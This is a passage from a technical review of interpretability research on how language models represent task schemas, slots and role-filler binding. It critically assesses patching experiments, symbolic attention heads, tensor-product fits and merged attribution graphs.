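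Several of Kim's other results fit the simpler explanation. In OPT-1.3B, a classifier could identify the task perfectly from layer 12 of 24 onwards, yet patches between 50% and 70% of the way through the model preserved little of the effect. Patches worked best between 75% and 92%, where the model is close to choosing a word. The same pattern appeared in Mamba, a type of model without attention. Kim takes this as a sign that task schemas are general, but any language model has to favour some class of words before it produces a word.

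In Llama-2-7B, Kim also took a late MLP vector from an animal-sounds prompt and added it to prompts without examples. The probability of the correct sound rose from 0.3% to 68.5%. A vector from another task raised it only to 0.5%, and a random vector to 2.4%, so the effect is specific to the animal-sounds vector. This seems to be better evidence because the answer had to match the animal, but the model already associates cows with mooing, so a general push towards animal sounds could be enough to produce the right one.

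Antonyms and plurals are harder to explain this way because their answers don't form an obvious class. Patches had a specific effect on these tasks too. In OPT-1.3B, it was 45 percentage points for antonyms and 21 for plurals, compared with 101 for animal sounds. But the effect was only 26 points when the answers were countries, which are an obvious class, so the size of the effect doesn't clearly favour either explanation.

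### What a double dissociation requires

To move a binding, Kim took two prompts, one pairing Tim with basketball and the other pairing him with tennis, and copied the entire residual stream at the last position from one to the other. In 62% of cases, the model's top answer became the sport from the source prompt. Kim compares this with moving the task, which succeeded in 100% of cases, and concludes that binding and task are separate mechanisms, calling the result a double dissociation.

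In neuropsychology, a double dissociation usually takes two patients, one who has lost ability X but kept Y, and another who has lost Y but kept X. Each patient must keep one of the abilities. Kim's patches would likewise have to move the task while leaving the pairings intact, and move a pairing while leaving the task intact.

Neither half of this has been shown. The binding patch replaced everything in the residual stream at that position, including any information about the task. Both prompts were about sports, so a change in the task would have gone unnoticed. A patch at layer 22 of 24 may also have moved the answer "basketball" itself rather than its link to Tim, as with the late patches in the grid experiments. Kim does not report whether the task patch leaves the pairings unchanged.

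The two success rates also use different criteria. Moving the task counted as a success if the probabilities shifted towards food words, but moving a binding counted only if one exact word was the top answer. The second criterion is much harder to meet, so the gap between 100% and 62% could appear even if a single mechanism produced both results.

A better test would give each person two properties. Suppose Tim plays tennis and eats pizza, Ana plays golf and eats sushi, and the question is which sport Tim plays. Intervening on the task should change the answer from tennis to pizza, and intervening on the person should change it to golf. If each intervention had only its own effect, researchers could change at least two parts of the model independently, which is close to what slots would require.

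Kim's explanation of the failed bindings is also weak. It rests on 11 failures. In eight of them, the model gave the answer from another example. Kim attributes these eight to recency bias, but counted answers from any wrong example, not just the latest. Kim also reports in one place that pairs to which the model already assigns a high probability bind better (83% against 42%), and in another that they bind worse, with the two figures swapped.

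### Completing a pattern of nonsense words

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used a task in which knowing the class of the answer doesn't help a model find it. Each prompt contains two examples of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and the start of a third, all made of tokens chosen at random from the model's vocabulary. For example, after "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest" and "ks ixe", the correct continuation is "ks". Llama-3.1 70B, a large open model, completed 95% of these prompts correctly.

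An ordinary induction circuit can't solve this by looking up what followed "ixe" earlier, because "ixe" has not occurred before. Yang and colleagues propose that three types of attention head work in sequence:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, compare the words within an example. At the second "iac", they find the match with the first word and record its place in the pattern, but not the word itself. The result amounts to the label A.
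2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt, where the model must produce the next word. They look back at the last word of each complete example, find the label A there, and predict that A comes next.
3. *Retrieval heads*, in late layers, use the label to find the word that fills A in the unfinished example, and copy "ks" to the output.

In this account, A is a slot whose label is independent of its filler, and the model has to look up the filler separately. This is similar to how a CSCG rebinds a learned route to new letters, except that the language model's weights stay fixed.

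The researchers tested the labels with an unusually good patching design. Here is a shortened version with one complete example:

- "cat dog cat, sun pen" follows ABA, so the next word is "sun".
- "dog cat cat, pen sun" follows ABB, so the next word is also "sun".

The two prompts have the same answer but follow different rules. If a patch from the ABB prompt carries the answer, the model should still answer "sun" on the ABA prompt. If the patch carries the label, the model should repeat the ABA prompt's second word, "pen", which is wrong for both original prompts. Carrying the answer could explain the effect of Kim's patch for bindings, but it could not make the model answer "pen" here.

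The score for each patch was

$$s = \big[f(c^*)_{y^*} - f(c^*)_{y}\big] - \big[f(c)_{y^*} - f(c)_{y}\big]$$

Here $f(c)_y$ is the model's raw score for the word $y$ in the original prompt $c$, and $c^*$ is the same prompt with the patch. In the example, $y$ is "sun" and $y^*$ is "pen". The score is positive if the patch moves the model's preference towards "pen".

Patches had this effect in the two places the theory predicted: early layers at the last word of each complete example, and middle layers at the end of the prompt. In a separate test, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the two words of the unfinished example. Patching then changed the answer mainly in later layers at the end of the prompt, as one would expect if retrieval heads fetch the actual word there.

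The heads' attention patterns also matched. On ABA prompts, abstraction heads attended from the third word of an example to the first, and on ABB prompts from the third to the second. When the researchers switched off the highest-scoring heads of any type, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. To get the same result with low-scoring heads from the same layers, or with heads chosen at random, they had to switch off almost all of the model's more than 5,000 heads.

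### How abstract the labels are

Yang and colleagues found traces of the actual words in the outputs of both the abstraction heads and the symbolic induction heads, so the labels are not entirely independent of the words they stand for. But a decoder trained on one set of words to recognize the rule from these outputs was over 98% accurate on a completely different set, so part of the activity must represent the rule in the same way whatever the words are.

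It's harder to say how general the slots are. In ABA, the A slot is always the first word of the example, so the label could mean "first word" and the rule could be "repeat the first word". Yang and colleagues theorize that abstraction heads copy positions, and they found that symbolic induction heads attend to words mainly based on their position within an example. A slot defined by position is still a slot, since any word can fill it, but the customer in a restaurant story stays the customer wherever the name appears. Researchers could test for that kind of slot using patterns in which the repeated word changes position between examples.

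The researchers found the same three stages in analogies between strings of letters and in analogies based on antonyms or synonyms, but different heads were often responsible. Heads that scored highly on the letter strings also tended to score highly on ABA and ABB, but scores for the verbal analogies correlated weakly or negatively with the others. So these models seem to use a similar procedure across tasks, with partly different components. The researchers found robust evidence for the full sequence in all 13 models tested except the four versions of GPT-2, which also did poorly on the task.

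The symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors (the two scores had a correlation of 0.86), and they overlapped very little with ordinary induction heads (0.11). This suggests that a function vector on this task might contain an instruction about which slot to use next, which the retrieval heads would apply to the given words.

In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, Wessel traced the three stages in three families of models and found that they operate long before a model becomes accurate. Patching in activity from prompts with more examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88% on prompts with one example, and from 1% to 56% on prompts with none. Patches to the induction stage worked even between prompts with no words in common, so the patches can't have carried a particular word. A second version, *In-Context Learning Amplifies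 a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, reports that function vectors alone raised accuracy to as much as 86% without examples.

Even a model with two layers can learn an abstract template and complete it correctly, according to *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025). *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on a similar task. When the training data had few words and few rules, the models first relied on simple word statistics and developed symbolic mechanisms only with further training. The same behaviour can therefore come from different mechanisms at different stages of training.

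For the retrieval heads to find "ks", the model must already have linked "ks" to the A slot. Yang and colleagues assume that it does this by adding a label to the vector at that word, as earlier work on binding had suggested, but they did not test this step themselves. Their experiments are therefore better evidence for slots than for how the model fills them.

### Roles signalled by a preposition

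The slots in ordinary sentences are less tidy than A and B. Linguists describe the participants in an event by their semantic roles, such as the goal of a delivery or the instrument used for it. In *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) looked for circuits that handle eight such roles in three sizes of Pythia, an open model with many saved training checkpoints, and in a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

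They wrote minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in just one respect. "The courier delivered the package to the" calls for a goal, such as "office". "The courier delivered the package with the" calls for an instrument, such as "truck". The researchers kept only pairs on which the model got both right, then estimated how much each link between components contributed to the difference. The estimate for a link from component $u$ to component $v$ is

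$$S_{u\to v} = \big(z_u^{\text{goal}} - z_u^{\text{instrument}}\big)^{\top}\,\bar g_v$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on each prompt, and $\bar g_v$ measures how sensitive the answer's score is to changes in the input to $v$. The estimate is large if $u$ behaves differently on the two prompts and the difference matters to $v$. The circuit for a role consists of the 200 links with the largest estimates.

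The results for four roles in the largest Pythia model were as follows. Training lasted 143,000 steps.

| Role | Share of attribution in top 20 nodes | Needed from step | Stable from step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | 91.7% | 32 | 128 |
| Location | 89.7% | 128 | 128 |
| Time | 91.0% | 512 | 5,000 |
| Beneficiary | 90.6% | never clearly | 50,000 |

Aljaafari and colleagues describe these circuits as highly localized. But the finished circuits contain only 31 to 36 nodes, so the top 20 would account for 56% to 65% of the total even if all the nodes mattered equally. The circuits are also small partly because the researchers kept a fixed number of links. Running the same analysis on a network with random weights would show how much of the concentration comes from the method.

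The timings are also hard to interpret. After 32 of 143,000 steps, a model can hardly have learned much about instruments. The researchers say that a circuit's structure settles before the model comes to depend on it, but the table shows the opposite order for instrument and time. They also infer that the circuits developed gradually, because their estimates of when any sudden change took place were very imprecise. For the time role, the confidence interval runs from step 128 to step 114,000, which is too wide to locate a sudden change but does not rule one out.

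Different models shared some of their most important nodes. The overlap (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either set) was 24% between the two smaller Pythia models and 51% between the largest Pythia and Llama. For links, it was only 11% to 17%. The researchers conclude that models reuse similar components but connect them differently. The lower overlap for links suggests that the connections differ, but the overlap for nodes is weak evidence that the shared nodes do the same thing. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so two heads with the same number may have different functions. Two models that both rely on most of their MLP layers will also overlap substantially, whatever those layers do.

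A more basic problem is that the task doesn't require any binding. The prompt about the courier doesn't mention an office or a truck, so the model has to come up with a suitable word. The preposition alone narrows the choice considerably, since "with the" often precedes a tool and "to the" often precedes a place. One of the example prompts is "The driver sent the wall about the", with "plan" as the expected answer. The sentence makes no sense, but "plan" is still a likely word after "about the".

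When the researchers paraphrased the prompts, the circuits for location and instrument stayed much the same, so they don't depend on one exact wording. This result is compatible with a slot that accepts only certain types of filler, like the slots in Minsky's frames, but it is just as compatible with associations between a few prepositions and classes of words. A stronger test would state who did what and then ask about it, with the roles expressed in different ways. For example, "The clerk gave Mary the book" and "Mary got the book from the clerk" should both put Mary in the recipient's slot.

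### Binding two words with a tensor product

If a model binds words to roles, it has to do so within vectors. Adding up the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" is not enough, because "dogs chase cats" would have the same total. Paul Smolensky, who co-wrote the 1986 paper on schemas in neural networks, soon afterwards proposed a solution called the tensor product representation, in which every filler and every role has a vector. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector, which gives a table of numbers. One then adds up the tables for all the pairs.

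Take John, who orders lasagna, and give each word and role a vector of two numbers:

- John = (1, 2) and lasagna = (3, 1)
- customer = (1, 1) and dish = (1, −1)

Binding John to the customer role and lasagna to the dish role gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

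To find out what was ordered, multiply the result by the vector for the dish role and divide by 2, the squared length of that vector:

$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}6\\2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

This is the vector for lasagna. The same operation with the customer role gives (1, 2), the vector for John. If the lasagna had ordered John, the table's top row would have been (4, 2) and its bottom row (3, −1), so the two situations have different tables.

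All four numbers in the table depend on both words, so no single number is the dish slot. The slot still exists in the sense that a simple operation recovers its contents exactly, because the two role vectors are at right angles. A similar operation would work if the vectors were only linearly independent, but with many overlapping roles recovery becomes approximate. So a model could have slots that nobody would find by examining its neurons one at a time, much as the room network had a kitchen schema without a kitchen unit.

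### Fitting a symbolic description

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, investigated whether ordinary networks arrive at such representations through training. Their method, DISCOVER, begins with a guess about the roles. For a list of letters, the roles might be positions from the left, positions from the right, or both. The researchers then fit an equation to the network's vectors:

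$$E \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $E$ is the network's vector for an input, $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the vectors for each filler and its role, and $\otimes$ is the multiplication from the example. $W$ and $b$ account for any stretching, rotation or shift the network applies to the whole representation. Training sets $f_i$, $r_i$, $W$ and $b$ so that the equation's output is as close as possible to the network's real vectors. The researchers then replace those vectors with the equation's output and check whether the network still gives the right answer.

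In small networks trained to reverse lists, the equation fit the networks' vectors almost perfectly when each letter's role combined its positions from both ends. It fit badly when all the letters had the same role, so the vectors encode the order. The 729 roles based on a letter's neighbours did worse than the 21 roles based on its position, so having more roles did not guarantee a better fit.

Seven LLMs gave similar results for the vector at the full stop after a sentence or list. The researchers had to train a separate decoder to reconstruct the text from that vector, so the results show what information the vector contains and how it is arranged, but not whether the LLM uses it. On complex sentences, roles based on word order fitted better than roles based on grammar.

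The more important experiment used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks that included arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and rewriting sentences in the passive voice. In every layer, McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's vectors for the variable part of the input, then let the model generate its answer from the replacements. With the best set of roles, accuracy was never more than 2.4 percentage points below that of the unmodified model.

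The best roles on all six tasks were specific to the task, such as "second letter in the list that is the value of x". They also described each token as containing information about the tokens before it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" includes "spy" as the subject, along with the other words. A simpler description, in which each token represents only itself, did worse.

### Editing one slot

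If the equation describes the vectors correctly, researchers should be able to replace one filler with another by subtracting the first one's contribution and adding the second's. McCoy and colleagues made 31 types of such edits to GPT-OSS, and on average the model gave the expected new answer 90.3% of the time. For example, changing the 3 to an 8 in −2 + 3 × (−4) should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time.

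The researchers also changed a word's role without changing the word itself. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" from describing the object to describing the subject. In 98% of such cases, the model responded as if it had read about polite economists. Similar edits succeeded 95.8% of the time when moving whole relative clauses and 95% when moving letters from one Python list to another. Edits that followed word order but ignored sentence structure did badly.

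Filler edits usually worked even when the researchers changed only the vectors at the word itself, which is much like replacing the word in the prompt. Role edits worked much less well unless the researchers also changed the vectors at other words, which suggests that GPT-OSS represents sentence structure across many positions. These results are hard to explain if the model treats its input as an unordered collection of words or uses only word order.

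These results do not show that the model has a separate mechanism for each slot. A complete edit changes every vector that should differ between the two sentences according to the equation, at every affected token and layer. The model then receives something close to its normal representation of the new sentence, so its new answer is not surprising. The results are informative because the researchers could calculate this representation by adding and subtracting contributions from roles and fillers, without running the model on the new sentence.

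### What a good fit can miss

An equation can fit a network well even if the network has no general method of binding. McCoy and colleagues showed this with a network that used a separate random vector for each combination of letter and position. The vector for C in third place was unrelated to the vector for C in fourth place, or to the vector for any other letter in third place. DISCOVER still fitted this network well because, with enough dimensions, the equation can act as a lookup table with an entry for each combination.

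They therefore refitted the equation with certain combinations left out, and tested it on those. For example, the fitting data might include C in every position but the third, and other letters in the third position, and the test would then be C in the third position. The equation failed completely on the network with random vectors but succeeded on a network they had built with real tensor products.

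The study compares its results on other networks with the best score possible without systematic binding. If an input contains $n$ new combinations, the equation could still identify the other items and place the $n$ remaining fillers at random in the $n$ empty slots. It would be right with probability $1/n!$, which is 50% for two new combinations and 17% for three. For GPT-OSS, the equation did substantially better than this on every task except arithmetic, one of the six. In the tests used to tune the method, accuracy on inputs with two new combinations was 43% for arithmetic, 94% for syllogisms and 100% for Python. The GPT-OSS results are the study's best evidence that the model's representations have separate parts for roles and fillers, at least outside arithmetic.

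However, the combinations were new only to the equation, and GPT-OSS may have seen them in training. The test therefore shows that its representations are systematic, but not that it can bind a word to a role in which it has never seen that word. McCoy and colleagues point out that neural networks often fail to do this. They suggest that a network may learn systematic representations only for the combinations it sees in training. If so, a model could appear to have general slots and still fail with new content.

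The fit also does not show which roles the model uses. A description that uses positions from both ends will fit a network that only counts from the left, because it includes the positions from the left. In the GPT-OSS experiments, the researchers chose the roles and wrote the programs that assigned them to words, but the model has to do this itself. When it runs the Python code, it must somehow determine that a letter belongs to the list called x, and the equation assumes this has already been done.

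McCoy and colleagues think that networks are approximately symbolic, and cite as evidence that the edits worked 90% of the time rather than always. But some of the failures could come from errors in the fitted equation, and those would not be evidence about the model. The researchers' other evidence is the decoder that reconstructed sentences from the full stop. It was right 71% of the time with vectors from the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96% of the time with the equation's versions of those vectors. They argue that the equation supplies a cleaner version of a structure that the LLM represents imperfectly. That is a reasonable explanation for what the decoder relies on, but the decoder is not part of the LLM.

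Even a perfect fit would describe a template already filled in. It would record that John is the customer and lasagna is the dish, but not that ordering leads to eating. In a CSCG, the transition tensor supplies that part of a schema, but DISCOVER has no equivalent. The attention heads described by Yang and colleagues come closer because they determine both which slot comes next and what fills it, though only for three-word patterns. Researchers could connect the two findings by checking whether symbol abstraction heads write the role vectors that DISCOVER recovers, and whether retrieval heads read them.

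## Graphs assembled from many prompts

Researchers can look for structure that persists across prompts by tracing many prompts and merging the traces into one graph. Dai, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this for five open models in *GraphGhost*. The most important nodes they found in the merged graphs were mostly punctuation marks, spaces and words like "the". These tokens may contribute to the models' reasoning, or they may rank highly only because they are common.

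### How GraphGhost merges traces

The smallest model was Qwen3-0.6B, with 28 layers, and the largest were two versions of Llama with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. The researchers gave the models arithmetic, logic and science questions from six datasets and had them write out their reasoning. They trained transcoders for every layer, then traced each answer backwards:

1. They draw an attribution graph for the answer token, keep the strongest links, and note which earlier tokens contributed.
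2. If a contributing token comes from the question, they stop there. If the model wrote it as part of its reasoning, they trace that token in the same way.
3. They add all the nodes and links to one graph for the whole dataset. A new link gets a weight of 1, and each repeat adds 1.

Each weight is therefore the number of times a link occurred, regardless of its strength. The labels matter even more. Dai, Guo and colleagues call the nodes neurons, but each node is a token paired with a layer, so every period at layer 22, in every prompt, becomes the same node.

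A toy example shows what this does. Suppose the prompts are "Double 4." and "Name the state containing Dallas." In the first trace, "double" and "4" feed the period, and the period and "4" feed the answer, "8". In the second, "Dallas" feeds the period, and both feed the answer, "Texas". The numbers of incoming links are:

| Node | First trace | Second trace | Merged graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| period | 2 | 1 | 3 |
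| "8" | 2 | – | 2 |
| "Texas" | – | 2 | 2 |
| "double", "4", "Dallas" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The period has the most incoming links in the merged graph, although in each separate trace it has no more than the answer does. The merged graph also contains a route from "double" to "Texas" that neither prompt used. A CSCG that accepts "bread and honey" has also merged routes, but it did so during training. In GraphGhost, the merging comes from the researchers' labels, so the new route is not evidence of what the model would do.

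The labels also separate items that a schema would group together. If one story has a customer called John and another has a customer called Mary, a restaurant schema puts both names in the same slot, but the merged graph gives each name its own node. Even if the model had such a slot, it would be hard to see in the graph.

### Which nodes come out on top

Dai, Guo and colleagues rank nodes by two standard measures. In-degree is the number of incoming links, which they interpret as a sign that a token gathers meaning from many others. PageRank, which Google's founders devised for web pages, gives a node a high score if high-scoring nodes link to it:

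$$PR(v) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\sum_{u\to v}\frac{PR(u)}{k_u}$$

Here $N$ is the number of nodes, $k_u$ is the number of links leaving node $u$, and $d$ is usually 0.85. A node with no outgoing links normally shares its score equally among all the nodes. To find the nodes that drive the output, the researchers first reversed the links into the output tokens. In the toy graph, this gives the period 47% of the total score, 3.6 times as much as the next node, compared with less than 2.5 times as much in the separate traces.

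In the real graphs, the space, the period and "the" were among the tokens with the most incoming links in most models. For Qwen3-0.6B on science questions, "the" had 26 incoming links at layer 1 and 481 at layer 25. The nodes with the highest PageRank were mostly in the last few layers. The period at layer 22 had strong links to output tokens in all four datasets that the researchers drew together. One of those tokens was "So", which often opens a new step of reasoning.

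### Muting the top nodes

To test whether these nodes matter, the researchers muted them one at a time by setting the activity at each node's token and layer to zero. In one case, muting "the" at layer 20 made an answer about the lungs switch from English to Chinese halfway through. In another, a model that had counted scissors as crayons gave the right total after the period was muted at layer 25.

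They built the graph from 100 samples and report effects across the full MAWPS dataset of 1,772 arithmetic word problems. The table gives the share of final answers that changed, whether for better or worse.

| Model | Top 10 nodes, average | Top 10, largest effect | Nodes 11–20, average | Nodes 11–20, largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58% | 97% | 38% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 96% | 34% | 90% |
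| Llama-8B | 28% | 84% | 25% | 50% |

The only control for muting the top ten nodes was muting the next ten. Dai, Guo and colleagues did not mute random nodes, or low-PageRank nodes for equally common tokens. The top ten and next ten also differ in depth. In Qwen3-0.6B, four of the top ten nodes are in the final layer, compared with one of the next ten, and muting nodes there directly affects the next word.

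Muting the space node in the final layer did the most damage in all three models. Most word tokens in these models include the preceding space, so a separate space token usually comes just before a number. Muting it would spoil the prediction of nearly every number, which is enough to change the answer to an arithmetic problem without disrupting a reasoning structure. Something similar seems to have happened when the researchers muted "the" in the final layer of Qwen3-0.6B. The model got stuck in a loop where "the" was always followed by "Sharper Information", as one might expect if that position had lost the context it needed to predict the next word.

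A different test, with better controls, kept only the question tokens that the traces had picked out and blanked out the rest. It compared this with keeping random tokens or those with the most attention. On arithmetic problems, the models could still give the same answer with half of the question gone, and the traced tokens preserved answers better than random ones. On science questions, the advantage over random tokens was smaller. So the traces find relevant words in individual questions, but this test does not use the merged graph.

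### Importance or frequency

A common token has more chances to gain links, and muting it changes the text in more places. Frequency could therefore explain both a token's high rank and the large effect of muting it. Dai, Guo and colleagues did not compare their rankings with token counts.

Their lists look much as they would if token frequency determined them. On MAWPS, the node with the highest PageRank in the final layer of Qwen3-0.6B was "0". In that dataset, 7 appears as "7.0", so a zero follows almost every whole number. The decimal point and the full stop are normally the same token, so their shared node combines two unrelated uses. On the logic dataset ProntoQA, the lists include "ump", a fragment of the invented nouns, such as "wumpus", used throughout its puzzles. The researchers take such differences between datasets as a sign that models activate different neurons for different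 domains, but token counts would differ in the same way.

*Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) compares hubs with token frequency, which GraphGhost does not. It defines a hub differently, as a token that is among a model's ten likeliest continuations for an unusually large number of texts. The top hubs were "the", "and", commas and newlines. How often a token acted as a hub had a rank correlation of at least 0.63 with its frequency in the dataset. For the Pythia model, the correlation was 0.71 with counts from the same collection of texts and only 0.25 with counts from a collection of books. A similar calculation for GraphGhost would need only token counts and the existing rankings.

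Common tokens may still matter for other reasons. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) found that deleting punctuation and function words from prompts consistently lowered performance, and *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-2 depends on its activity at periods in layers 0 to 4, although other models behaved differently. Both results can be explained without a schema. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that extremely large activations occur almost only at the first token and at delimiters such as periods and newlines, so muting a delimiter could disrupt the model regardless of the text's subject. A fair control would mute the same number of positions in the same layer, at tokens with a similar frequency but a lower PageRank.

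### Token merging and memorized graphs in small transformers

The idea that tokens gather meaning from other tokens is easier to check in models that work on explicit graphs. In *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained five-layer transformers from scratch on three types of puzzle. Each prompt lists a graph's links by node number, and the model must find a path between two nodes, a path in a graph whose nodes have labels, or the triangles in the graph. The models solved between 92% and 99% of the puzzles correctly. The researchers then traced the models with transcoders and proposed two mechanisms.

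**Token merging** combines information about several tokens in one vector. *GraphGhost* gives an example in which the prompt lists the links 1–5, 3–0, 4–5, 4–2, 5–7 and 5–0 and asks for a path from 4 to 7. Both 5 and 2 follow 4, so looking up what follows 4 isn't enough to choose the next step. In the trace for such a path, the middle layers merge the nodes of the links 4–5 and 5–7, which leads to the right next step, 5. On the graphs with labels, 94% of the tokens in the traces were relevant to the answer, and 225 of 264 merges involving the starting node happened at layer 3. In denser graphs, merging tended to happen at higher layers. *GraphGhost* doesn't report what share of randomly chosen tokens would have been relevant, or any interventions on the merged vectors.

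In **structural memorization**, a model stores a graph in its weights. All the training prompts showed pieces of one larger graph, which the models learned. Given only a node number, a model could predict the node's neighbours. When the larger graph had ten nodes, a model learned to find paths without a list of links before it learned to use only the links in the prompt. When the graph had 50 nodes, some of the model's paths used links that were in the larger graph but not in the prompt. That model was trained on paths of three to five steps but could also produce correct paths of more than ten. In a model with longer vectors (192 numbers instead of 96), the embedding layer alone captured all of a node's neighbours.

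A memorized graph is useful, but it is tied to particular nodes, so it isn't a template. Token merging is closer to a template because the same procedure works on a different set of links in each prompt. But the models had seen all the node numbers in training, so this does not show that they could handle new symbols. Token merging also differs from what GraphGhost measures. In the small models, merging joins the two ends of a link within one prompt, whereas the in-degree of "the" in a merged graph is the total number of its sources across all the prompts.

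### How much a small subgraph can hold

GraphGhost also discards most of each trace, so it matters how much of a computation a small graph can contain. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) measured this in ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using about 5,000 short passages from Wikipedia. Its graph has a link for each contribution by an attention head, an MLP layer or the residual stream at each token. For 100 tokens in a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, that is about 5 million links.

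Their method, s-Trace, starts from the last token in the last layer and works backwards. At each step it adds the link that supplies the largest share of the input to any node it has already reached, until it has $s$ links. The researchers then switch off all the other links and compare the predictions that remain, $\hat{P}$, with the model's original predictions, $P$:

$$\delta = \tfrac12 \sum_{v} \lvert P(v) - \hat{P}(v)\rvert$$

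The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The error $\delta$ is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

As the subgraph grew, the error fell in two phases. It fell steeply in the *construction phase*, as the subgraph grew from 0.01% to 1% of all links. About 0.1% of the links were enough to recover the most likely next token, and 80% of those were in the early and early-middle layers. At 1%, the subgraph recovered 40% to 60% of the probability in the model's predictions. In the *refinement phase*, additional links, increasingly from attention heads in later layers, slowly improved the rest of the distribution.

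A subgraph with 0.1% of the 5 million links can predict the model's top choice, but that is still 5,000 links, far too many for anyone to read as a diagram. The method ranks links by size rather than by their effect on the output, but its subgraphs did better than random ones of every size. A better method might find smaller subgraphs.

The overlap between passages is more important for schemas. At 0.1%, two random passages shared about half of their combined components, much more than chance would produce. Random sentences from Wikipedia need not share a schema, so this common core is probably general machinery for predicting text. If so, a merged graph would have a stable core even if its prompts had no schema in common. Unlike Dai, Guo and colleagues, Kervadec and colleagues checked for frequency. The models used less computation when the predicted token was common, with correlations between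 −0.22 and −0.45, and the researchers advise allowing for this in studies of circuits.

### When a shared graph is not a shared mechanism

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found the same kind of common core in circuits for six tasks in five models. On a typical task, 88.6% of the attention heads and MLP layers in the circuit for one example belonged to a set that recurred in at least half of the examples. This consistency may not reflect a schema for the task, because removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on it by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For circuits made of individual neurons, that difference was 29.4 points, so they were specific to their tasks, but only 3.9% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit belonged to the recurring set. Li and Subramani also compared each circuit with random components matched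 for number and type, which is close to the control that GraphGhost lacks.

A merged circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour well and still be a mixture. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately combined addition with entity binding, a task in which the model reads which object is in which box and then says what one of the boxes contains. They scored each circuit's faithfulness, where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with the circuit disabled.

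| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit worked for both tasks, but 98% of its links came from one or both of the separate circuits, so it was mostly two mechanisms in one diagram. The same can happen within a single task. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A general mechanism for reading a slot should not depend so much on where the filler appears. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts with similar traces before merging them.

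Another remedy is to change how the scores are combined. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) keeps one fact fixed, varies the wording over $m$ prompts, and follows features instead of tokens. It adjusts for the typical score in each prompt and then combines a feature's scores $\Phi(p)$ with a power mean:

$$\left(\frac1m\sum_p \Phi(p)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

If one feature scores 1 on each of four prompts and another scores 4 on one prompt and 0 on the rest, their ordinary averages are equal. With $\rho = \tfrac12$, which rewards breadth, the first gets 1 and the second 0.25. With $\rho = 2$, which rewards peaks, the first still gets 1 but the second gets 2. A feature that is active in all text would also score well for breadth, so a comparison with unrelated prompts is still needed.

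Researchers can also keep the individual graphs separate and look for a layout that recurs with different contents. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* used an LLM to group the features in graphs for two-step questions about capitals, and 97 of 100 prompts had a group for the intermediate place. *ADAG* instead pools a dataset of such questions and sorts the features into 64 groups by their patterns of attribution, so features can be grouped together without sharing a token. These methods come closer to what a template requires, because Texas and California can occupy the same position in the layout. However, chaining two memorized facts would produce the same layout.

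## One logic problem in fifteen notations

If a model has a schema for a type of problem, the schema should depend little on how the problem is written. In May 2026, Yang and colleagues argued in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation* that the notation shapes the schema, which in turn affects the model's performance. (This is a different group from the one that studied patterns of nonsense words.) Yang's group wrote the same logic problems in 15 notations, and the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open model, ranged from 12.5% to 100%. But some of the notations leave out information that the problem requires, and the paper's evidence about the model's internals is weak.

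### The argument

Yang and colleagues define a schema in terms of how knowledge is activated and organized, because a model can know something and still fail to use it. They consider ordinary language a bottleneck because it is ambiguous and leaves a lot out. They give the example of a numerical weather model, which contains about $10^{14}$ bits of information, while a forecast in words contains about $10^2$.

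They rank notations in four levels. Level 0 is ordinary language, level 1 is structured formats that remove ambiguity, and level 2 is code and mathematics. Level 3 is formal models of a whole domain, such as proofs in the language Lean or planning languages for robots. They expect the next big improvement to come from better notations, not just from larger models or external tools, and they want AI systems eventually to design their own notations.

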